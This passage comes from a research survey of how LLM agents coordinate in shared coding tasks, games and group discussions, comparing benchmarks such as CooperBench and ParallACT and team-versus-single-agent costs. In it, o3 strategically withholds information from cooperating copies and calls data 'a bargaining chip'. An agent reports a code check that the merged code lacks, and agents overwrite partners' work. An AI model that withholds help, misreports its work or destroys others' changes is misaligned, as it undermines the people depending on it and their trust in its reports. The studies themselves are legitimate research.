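The researchers report that pairs using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half the single-agent rate, and call this loss the "curse of coordination". The total workload is the same, but the single agent has read both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair has read only one. As in the coordination game with private clues, the pair has to exchange information to learn what a single agent would already know.

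The difficulty of the coding doesn't explain the gap. In a revised version of the study, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks in which each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of the best models still failed about half of them. Pairs of human developers working under the same restrictions solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved only three.

In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent brings an extra feature that has to work. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed about 68.6% of the time in a group of two, 57% in a group of three and 47% in a group of four. The actual results for three and four agents were lower, perhaps because the number of pairs that can conflict grows faster than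 the number of agents, from one pair with two agents to six with four. The 46 tasks came from only three groups of features and were unusually easy for pairs, so the figures may not hold for other tasks.

### Agreeing on where to edit but not on what to build

To find out whether messages helped, Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without them. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| | Without messages | With messages |
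|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Git merge only | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5, after repairs to the merge | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Git merge only | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after repairs to the merge | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Messages helped the agents avoid interfering with each other, so more of their changes merged without a conflict. But after the repairs, the pairs without messages reached the same level. The agents used as much as a fifth of their steps to communicate and gained almost nothing that simple software couldn't provide.

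Two agents have a conflict of place when they edit the same lines, and a conflict of meaning when their changes make different assumptions about what the code should do. Git only compares text, so it detects conflicts of place but misses conflicts of meaning, such as the mismatched years in the bicycle report.

In one failed run, an agent changed a function to accept a list of files instead of a single file name. Its partner kept writing code for the old version. After the merge, the program passed a list to a command that expected one name, and the command failed.

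Another pair worked on Jinja, a template engine. Each agent had to add an option to a function that groups items, such as users by city. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The agent responsible for the capitalization option correctly said that the function should ignore capitalization by default. Its partner added both options to its own copy and reported the opposite default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed.

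The instructions may have encouraged this focus on where to make edits. Khatua and colleagues repeatedly told the agents to prevent merge conflicts by agreeing on exact files and line ranges, but said little about agreeing on how the features should behave. They had developed these instructions by correcting failures in earlier trials, and many of those failures involved overlapping edits. Agents with different instructions might have talked more about how the features should behave.

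### Why agreements broke down

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent doesn't take account of what its partner has said it is doing | 42% | One agent planned to call a function from its partner, and the partner explained where it would insert its code. The first agent then worked as if that code would not exist. |
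| Commitment: an agent doesn't keep a promise, or promises something its partner can't check | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so. The merged code didn't contain the check. |
| Communication: the agents don't exchange the information they need | 26% | One agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered. |

These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to rank the causes with much confidence. The causes are also hard to tell apart. In the example of a broken promise, the researchers could see that the check was missing after the merge, but the agent may never have written it or the merge may have dropped it, and these problems need different remedies.

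The partner had no way to find out in time that something had gone wrong with that check, because it couldn't see the other copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes this problem worse, because models learn to distrust claims they can't verify. That distrust is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but a partner in a separate workspace can offer little except claims. The researchers didn't test this idea. It might explain why agents disregard each other's plans, but it doesn't explain the missing check, where the partner believed a report that it should have doubted.

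Successful pairs made promises that were easier to rely on. Some divided the roles and had both agents confirm the split, so neither depended on a message the other might have missed. Others gave each agent exclusive use of particular files or lines. In others, one agent proposed complete alternative plans, including what each agent would do, and the other chose one. All three habits were rare.

Merge conflicts were also less common when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, occurring in 29% of those runs and 52% of the others. The difference appeared at almost every level of difficulty, though agents that plan early may also be better in other ways. Runs without conflicts contained more references to specific lines and files, and a higher ratio of plans to questions. For conflicts of meaning, Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the exact definition of a shared function into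 a message. In the Jinja case, that would have shown the two defaults side by side.

### ParallACT: requests from different users

The agents in CooperBench know that they share a task. But in a large company, two programmers may each ask their own agent to change the same code without knowing about the other's request. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 instances. Each instance combines a task from SWE-bench Pro with a new request that affects the same code. The researchers wrote 27 instances by hand and checked the other 128, which they generated with GPT-5.6 Sol.

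In the 70 complementary instances, each request depends on the other. In one, a program identifies network devices to look up their security flaws. One user wants it to recognise a certain make of switch, and the other wants it to choose the right software labels for each recognised device. The final test passes only if the two parts work together.

The 85 contradictory instances require changes to the same piece of code, and these changes clash if each agent works alone. For example, one user wants new rules for which variable names are valid, while another wants the same function to accept names containing dots. The requests are compatible, since a programmer who knew about both could write one function that satisfies both users.

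The researchers kept a contradictory instance only if the two reference solutions failed when software combined them, so agents that work independently are very likely to fail on these instances. The benchmark measures how well agents handle such clashes, but Mediratta and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how common the clashes are.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary instances. When agents worked in parallel, the researchers tried three ways of merging their changes and counted the attempt as a success if any of the three worked. The cost column shows spending on tokens relative to a single agent given both requests.

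| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Complementary: success | Contradictory: relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents that don't know of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents that know of each other but can't communicate | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two agents with messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| The same, with instructions to check in at set points | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
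| Two agents with separate inboxes that check in at set points | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Two agents with messages that also know each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents take two turns each | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |
| One agent delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |

The fall from 62% to 16% on contradictory instances came mostly from combining the agents' changes, rather than from the quality of each agent's code. When the agents didn't know of each other, one agent's changes passed their own tests in 68% of cases and the other's in 92%. If these results were independent, both would pass about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the single agent's rate. When the researchers let each agent run its own tests while it worked, nearly all the separate solutions passed, but only 38% of the combinations did.

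Contradictory and complementary instances also failed differently. In 58% of the contradictory failures among parallel agents, both halves worked alone but no combination did, and nearly all of these had a merge conflict. Conflicts of meaning were more common in the complementary instances. In 53% of their failures, the changes merged without a conflict, but the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats for the part they shared.

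### Taking turns and delegating both requests

Letting one agent finish before the other starts recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost. The second agent can read the first agent's code and adapt to it, so it doesn't have to rely on messages. The success rates of 54% and 77% weren't significantly different from those of a single agent, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Giving each agent a second turn raised costs without a reliable gain.

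In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory instances, an agent deleted at least half of the lines the other had just added. Across the turn-taking runs, giving agents a record of earlier edits raised the rate of such overwriting from 15% to 30%, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to discourage overwriting. The agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. This was understandable, because their instructions said that another agent had worked on the code but not that it had been working on a different request.

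Mediratta and colleagues argue that taking turns would be too slow with hundreds of agents. That is true if each agent has to wait before starting. But agents could work in parallel and take turns only at the end, with each adapting its changes to the latest shared version before adding them.

The agent that delegated both requests did nearly as well as the agent that carried them out itself. It had seen both requests, so it could tell each subagent about the shared code or run the subagents one after the other. Delegating hurt six combinations of open models and harnesses more. These attempted all 155 instances, and their average success fell from 60% to 46% on contradictory instances and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones. When the agents took turns, these models did almost exactly as well as the single agent.

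### Messages that arrived too late

Knowing that a peer existed made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8. Messages helped somewhat, but only the separate inboxes produced a significant gain on contradictory instances, and that was one of many comparisons. The open models' success on contradictory instances also rose slightly, from 19% when they only knew of each other to between 23% and 28% with messages.

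The messages were mostly relevant. In 88% of contradictory and 76% of complementary conversations, Claude's agents discussed the code that their requests shared, and in most they reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. An agent in ParallACT has to run a command to see its messages, and most checked only near the beginning and end of their work. Messages in CooperBench appeared automatically, so the unread messages in ParallACT were at least partly due to tool design.

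Agreement wasn't enough either. On contradictory instances, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still had a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Some agents agreed on a design and then both wrote it into the same function, where Git reported conflicts over small differences in variable names, quotation marks or line order. Other agents each left the merging to their partner. These agents were often trying to keep their promises, but they hadn't settled who would build what they had agreed on.

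When the agents also knew each other's request, they gave one agent responsibility for the disputed code in 85% of contradictory conversations. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In this condition, the agents also learned that someone would merge their work and that both requests had to hold afterwards, which the ordinary messaging instructions didn't mention. They could also wait for a reply. The improvement may therefore come partly from a clear common goal and a better messaging tool.

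### Social intelligence or poor working conditions?

Khatua and colleagues attribute the failures in CooperBench to a lack of "social intelligence", by which they mean the ability to understand others, communicate and coordinate. The senior author, Diyi Yang, calls this the key bottleneck, ahead of coding skill, in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. Human pairs did well on the tasks, which shows that partners who work separately can manage them. But human developers also have more experience with shared programming tools, so their success doesn't show which skill the agents lack.

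Later tests changed the working conditions but kept the same model. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares several arrangements on the same 50 tasks. A fuller report, CooperBench (2026), gives further results for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two peers with messages only | 13 |
| One agent | 24 |
| Two peers with a shared Git repository | 28 |
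| A lead and a member with a shared task list and scratchpad | 31 |
| The same team without the task list | 20 |
| The same team without the scratchpad | 15 |

A shared repository more than doubled the peers' success, so isolation probably caused much of the original loss. The team's results also fell sharply without its shared task list or scratchpad. But small differences in the table mean little. When the project repeated two of the tests, a single agent solved 27 tasks and the peers with shared Git solved 25, the reverse of their order in the table.

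On the whole benchmark, a single GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the tasks, two peers with shared Git solved 51%, and a lead with one member solved 61%. The gap between peers and a single agent was much smaller than in January. The better model is probably not the main reason, because GPT-5.5 pairs that could communicate only by message solved 26% of the 50-task subset, about the same as GPT-5 pairs had on the full set.

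Sharing a repository created additional problems. Most of the peers' failures (72%) occurred before any test could run, usually because the merged code wouldn't load. The revised paper by Khatua and colleagues likewise lists trouble with version control tools among the main causes of failure. An agent may understand its partner perfectly and still damage the code when merging the partner's changes.

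In 32% of the shared-Git runs, both agents submitted identical code. Some of these submissions must have included both features, because 51% of pairs passed and only 13% submitted different changes that merged cleanly. Many of the other successes probably came from agents that had each put together a complete version. The project's report, however, describes identical submissions as a failure in which both copies end up with only one of the features.

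There is less evidence that a weak harness was to blame. Working alone, GPT-5.5 solved 28 of the 50 tasks in a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, and 27 in Codex. Two GPT-5.5 agents working as peers with shared Git solved 20 of 48 in the simpler harness and 25 of 50 in Codex. The harness may matter more for pairs than for single agents, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

A more elaborate system, described in *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did remove the loss for another model. Relic turns recurring problems between agents into rules that the software enforces, such as a review before anyone changes a shared interface. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26, two peers in the benchmark's standard arrangement solved 13, and two peers in Relic solved 28. Both pairs used the same model and presumably had the same social intelligence.

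Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. On the remaining 469, peers with shared Git solved 59%, a lead and a member solved 74%, and peers in Relic solved 79%. Success rates on the full benchmark may therefore understate what single agents and pairs can do. The exclusion doesn't undermine comparisons between arrangements, as long as they all use the same tasks.

Some researchers try to prevent conflicts rather than teach agents to resolve them. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. A planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents working at the same time, and software merges a change to a shared interface before any code that relies on it. How the planner divides the work matters. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), parallel agents passed 57.7% of tests when each took different files, about the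 same as agents working in sequence (56.8%), but 68.1% when closely linked code stayed together. A planner needs to know about all the requests in advance, however, and the users in ParallACT can't provide that information.

Agents may lack social skill even under better working conditions. In CooperBench, messages reached the agents automatically, but some still worked as if their partner's code would never exist. Researchers could measure this skill separately by pairing an agent with a scripted partner that answers every question and keeps every promise, and giving both a shared repository and familiar tools. If the agent still built on wrong assumptions about its partner's work, neither the workspace nor the partner would be a plausible explanation.

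## Experiments with groups of agents in games and discussions

When two coding agents fail at a shared task, the cause may be a misunderstanding, a broken promise or trouble with the tools for merging code. Games and structured discussions remove most of the technical work, so researchers can more easily see how agents treat each other. Researchers can also test much larger groups this way.

### When helping costs nothing

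Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which agents have no reason to refuse help. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. The agents start with different shares of 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as much information as they like without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy.

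An agent earns revenue only from its own tasks, so sharing does not affect its earnings, but every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can ask in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A scripted team that followed this policy finished 204.

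The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79% of that optimum. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, so a more capable model can do worse. Across all eight, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results therefore don't show whether more capable models usually do better or worse.

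Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one version, software makes all the requests, and the agents decide whether to answer them. In the other, software truthfully answers every request, so the agents only have to ask for what they need and submit their tasks. The table shows performance as a share of the optimum.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
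|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it. By contrast, o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't depend on replies from other copies of itself. It used terms such as "withhold" or "leverage" in 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, and called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

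The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as unwilling. Its output fell by two thirds when software took over the requests, but a reluctance to share should have limited its output just as much before. With automated requests, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, compared with 95% in the ordinary game, and failing to submit finished work isn't withholding. The large number of automatic requests may have distracted it. Only 0.1% of its notes contained the language common in o3's.

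### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two agents can communicate well enough to solve a maze together on a six-by-six grid. Each agent gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents talk in free text and must agree on every move. Their score depends on how far they get along the shortest route. If that route takes eight steps and they finish two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75.

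The researchers first had 32 models solve mazes alone, both with a complete map and with two half-maps. The half-maps gave one agent the same information that a pair has between them. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a complete map, and nearly all did worse still when each half went to a separate copy of the model. Performance dropped especially sharply for small models distilled from larger ones, such as GPT-5 nano.

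Some of this loss may come from the rules. A pair has to agree on each move, while a lone agent can plan the whole route and review it before submitting. But the conversations also contain clear misunderstandings. In one, a Grok 3 agent gave coordinates with the row first, and its partner read them with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mistake.

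Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening messages, o3 defined the coordinates, described its map and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini began less clearly, o3 tended to imitate its style instead of correcting it.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a weak model took its place. This greatly improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't supply the route. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget would do better to use the strongest model to set up a shared task than to bring it in later to fix problems.

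### Scoring skill and coordination separately

Timing doesn't matter in the maze, which tests whether two agents can share a map, but it does in ALEM, a game world that Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. Three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts the work and another has to finish it within a short time. ALEM scores these joint tasks separately from ordinary progress in the game.

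The table shows results on the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward in each category.

| Team of three | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

The two columns have different maximums, so Gemini's scores don't show that it coordinates better than it plays. The order of the models is more informative. GPT-5.4 made twice as much ordinary progress as Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, but scored less than half as much for coordination, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. GPT-5.4's agents traded with each other more than any other model's, so they helped one another, but this help rarely led to joint action.

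Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. In CooperBench, by contrast, messages between coding agents brought almost no gain once software had repaired the merge. One likely reason is that a short message can settle a target and a time, but agents must exchange much more detail to write compatible code. Gemini arranged timing in 36% of its messages, compared with 22% for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which coordinated less well.

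Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams that each combined three different models. All six scored lower on coordination than the average for the same models working with copies of themselves. The average gap was 3.3 points. Five of the six teams nevertheless scored higher on ordinary progress. These results are consistent with copies coordinating partly through shared habits, but they are preliminary because most of the mixed teams played only ten games.

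### Why teams dilute their experts

A team may communicate well and still make poor use of what its members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory and Apple, tested whether teams do as well as their best member. Four agents each gave an opinion, discussed their opinions for four rounds and then voted.

In one task, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. One agent, the expert, receives the coast guard's reasoning about each item. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions. When the team didn't know who the expert was, its error was 56% larger than the expert's own. It was 59% larger when the prompt named the expert and urged the others to defer, so finding the expert was not the main difficulty.

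Averaging can produce this result. Suppose an item belongs in 3rd place. The expert puts it there, and the other three agents put it 11th. If the team takes the average, the item ends up in place

(3 + 11 + 11 + 11) ÷ 4 = 9,

which is six places off. If the others had deferred, the error would have been zero. The loss also grows with the size of the team. With one expert and one other agent, the average is 7, or four places off. With one expert and seven others, it is 10, or seven places off. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight, and the larger teams did fall further behind their experts.

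The agents' discussions often have an effect similar to averaging, although the agents don't calculate an average. In one conversation about survival on the Moon, the expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits already controlled temperature. A teammate praised these points and then proposed a compromise that moved the unit up anyway. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams that deferred more to the expert did better. This is only a correlation, and experts that argue badly may cause both the compromise and the error.

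One advantage of averaging is that a saboteur in a team of four can move the average by only a quarter of the distance between its position and everyone else's. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to argue for the worst possible ranking, the team's results were barely worse.

The paper's results on question-answering benchmarks are more favourable to teams than its summary suggests. On these benchmarks, the "expert" is a model that can answer a given question correctly, so it changes from one question to the next.

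| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

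Pappu and colleagues compare teams with a hypothetical team that answers correctly whenever any member can. Teams that did not know who the expert was fell short of it by up to 41%, a figure the paper wrongly reports as applying even to teams that did know. Teams that did know fell short by at most 24%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The hypothetical team also benefits from lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time.

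Even when teams knew which member could answer each question, as no real team would, they achieved less than half of the possible gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Without that information, teams matched or fell short of their best model on every benchmark. The failure to defer to a named expert is clearest in the ranking tasks, which used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

### Larger groups and lasting splits

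Adding agents can also provide useful evidence if each sees something different. In Pavlova and Tanaka's *Flag Game* (2026), each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the group tries to identify the country. In the main version, a randomly chosen agent tells another which country it suspects, and this repeats many times. Each agent remembers only the last eight messages it received.

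With GPT-4o, the average share of agents that named the right country was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger ones. Larger groups agreed on a wrong answer less often, but more of them split into two lasting camps. In one game with the French flag, a group of 4 had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

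To see how such a split can arise, suppose each agent has a 20% chance of seeing a piece of evidence that clearly points to the right country and a 3% chance of seeing one that seems to point to another. Agents with clear evidence stick to their view, and the rest copy what they hear.

| Group size | Chance that nobody has clear evidence for the truth | Chance that somebody has clear evidence for the rival |
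|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 11% |
| 16 | 3% | 39% |
| 64 | Almost 0% | 86% |

A group of 16 nearly always includes an agent that can lead it to the correct answer, and often has none that will hold out for the rival answer. A group of 64 usually has both, so neither side can persuade everyone. This explains why larger groups are less often unanimous, but it doesn't fully explain why their average accuracy is lower. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, accuracy falls only if the undecided agents also accept one answer more readily than the other.

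Corrections also had less effect in larger groups. When the researchers gave one eighth of the agents a clear view of the flag, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points in groups of 8 but only 17 points in groups of 128. They warn against applying the results directly to working systems. The best group size here was 16, but it could easily differ for another task or a different mix of evidence.

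Mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better at a version of this game than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate individually but made different kinds of mistakes, which is useful when a group is pooling evidence. Mixing models hurt coordination in ALEM, where different habits are less useful because three agents have to strike the same target at the same moment.

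When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents in the information-sharing game, the optimum roughly doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the optimum fell from 79% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 51%. Both models completed more tasks in total, but fewer than twice as many.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that some models can reach complete agreement in groups of up to 1,000. This widely reported result seems to contradict the evidence that coordination breaks down in larger groups. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents see everyone else's current choice and choose again. They have no memory of earlier rounds and no instructions to agree.

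Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The chance that an agent then chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 3 then joins the majority 77% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 only 55% of the time. Below a β of 1, no lasting majority forms. Quick and complete agreement requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

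For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The figures for the largest groups are rough because the researchers timed only one run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents.

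The cause of the limit is unsettled. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a re-analysis that puts GPT-4 Turbo's limit at about 1,600, argues that the limit comes from how the models perceive the group. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in performance when they gave models simple counting tasks of different lengths.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, compares these limits with the 150 to 200 relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because the agents have no relationships to maintain and each sees a complete list of everyone's choices. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that reaching agreement is only one precondition for teamwork, and that the study doesn't prove large groups can handle complicated joint projects yet.

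In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number when none of them had a reason to prefer one number over another. The groups often failed even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, usually because they ran out of time or stopped converging. Larger groups did worse.

### Agreement and useful coordination

Following the majority helps when any shared choice will do, as with a naming convention, but it can do harm when one choice is better than another. In the bicycle example, agents that follow the majority could settle on financial-year figures as firmly as on the calendar-year figures that the client wants. A later paper by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), found that agents that behave well individually can settle into harmful collective choices through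 conformity alone. Restoring the original conditions doesn't necessarily undo the shift.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) shows that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects don't change in a simple way as groups grow. Testing each model alone may not reveal these problems.

Some tasks require agents to behave differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 53 and every agent guesses 5, the total of 50 is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total of 60 is too high. They can alternate between these totals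 forever unless some agents change their guess while others keep theirs.

Riedl wanted to measure whether such a group does more than its members do separately. One of the tests uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing helps to predict another:

score = information in the group's current result about its next result − the sum of what each agent's current guess reveals about that next result.

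A positive score means that the group has a pattern that its members don't show individually. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 equally often, and matches are as common as mismatches. If a match always leads to another match and a mismatch to another mismatch, knowing whether they match now gives one bit of information about the next result. Either agent's choice alone gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. But the test can miss real coordination. If ten agents' choices each give the same bit of information, the score subtracts that bit ten times, giving 1 − 10 = −9.

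Tests that combined the results from 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents showed clear signs of such patterns. The evidence for any one group was much weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups had a statistically significant score, below the 5% expected by chance. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing many groups than to checking a particular team.

Riedl also varied the prompt. Some agents received only the rules, some also received an invented personality, and some received the rules, a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Agents given that instruction took on more distinct roles, and their behaviour became more closely linked to the group's result. But success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

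Groups did better when their members were aligned with the common result and also contributed in different ways, but neither alignment nor varied contributions predicted success alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that performance improves only when both are present. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which is a statistical association in a single game.

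Human groups can solve the same game by dividing into roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared models with human groups of 2 to 17 and found the models more volatile and more inclined to act, which is a handicap in a game where some members need to keep still.

### What carries over to real work

Many of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. De Marzo and colleagues' limits, the ranking tasks and the Flag Game's peak at 16 agents rest on models from 2024 or earlier. The mazes, the information-sharing game and Riedl's experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. ALEM provides the best evidence here on models from 2026. The exact group sizes and success rates have probably changed, but a newer model that compromises with an expert will still dilute the expert's knowledge in the same way.

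Simple games can show that a failure happens even when the usual explanations are ruled out. In Yadav and colleagues' game, o3 did poorly even though agents lost nothing by helping each other. The games are much weaker evidence of how often such failures occur at work, where developers can change the conditions. For example, a company could put all the relevant documents in a shared folder so that agents never need to ask each other for them. This resembles the version of the game in which software answered every request, where o3 reached 95% of the optimum.

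Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap between lone agents and pairs may be wider in complex work than in mazes. The coding experiments only partly support this, since a shared repository nearly closed the gap there.

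## Comparisons of agent teams with a single agent

Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's team solved fewer office tasks than the model did alone. Other researchers, who made this kind of comparison their main subject, disagree about whether teams are worth their cost. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they held equal between teams and single agents.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

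If five agents discuss a question for three rounds, they make 15 calls to a model, while a single agent may make only one. When the team does better, the reason may be the discussion or the extra attempts. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, the majority answer will be right 68% of the time, without any discussion.

*More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) reported gains from sampling several answers and taking a vote, and counted every sampled answer as an agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, treats the same method as a single-agent baseline because no call receives another's output. This choice can reverse whether a team does better than a single agent. In data from Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% on average for one attempt and 74.7% for a vote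 among five answers taken before any debate.

A discussion also costs more than the number of calls suggests, because the agents have to read each other's answers. A debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as roughly

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, three rounds and an r of 0.2, that is 15 + 8 = 23 attempts.

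Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate attempts and got 56.7% of multiple-choice questions right, while a vote among 16 attempts got 58.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, while five separate attempts did so on 2.4%, so agreement after a debate is a poor sign that an answer is correct.

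Tools and prompts have to match too. If only the team can run code, or only its prompt contains advice on the task, the comparison partly measures the effect of the tool or the advice. No comparison can equalize every resource, since a team may take less time but use more tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes crediting a gain to teamwork only if the single agent used at least as much of the chosen resource as the team, and ruling out a gain if a single agent did at least as well as the team while using no more of that resource.

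The same paper audits nine studies, covering 123 cases in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline with several attempts. Against that stronger baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared. Most of those 53 were small enough to be noise, and six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the count doesn't show how often teams help in general.

### Six team designs on the same questions

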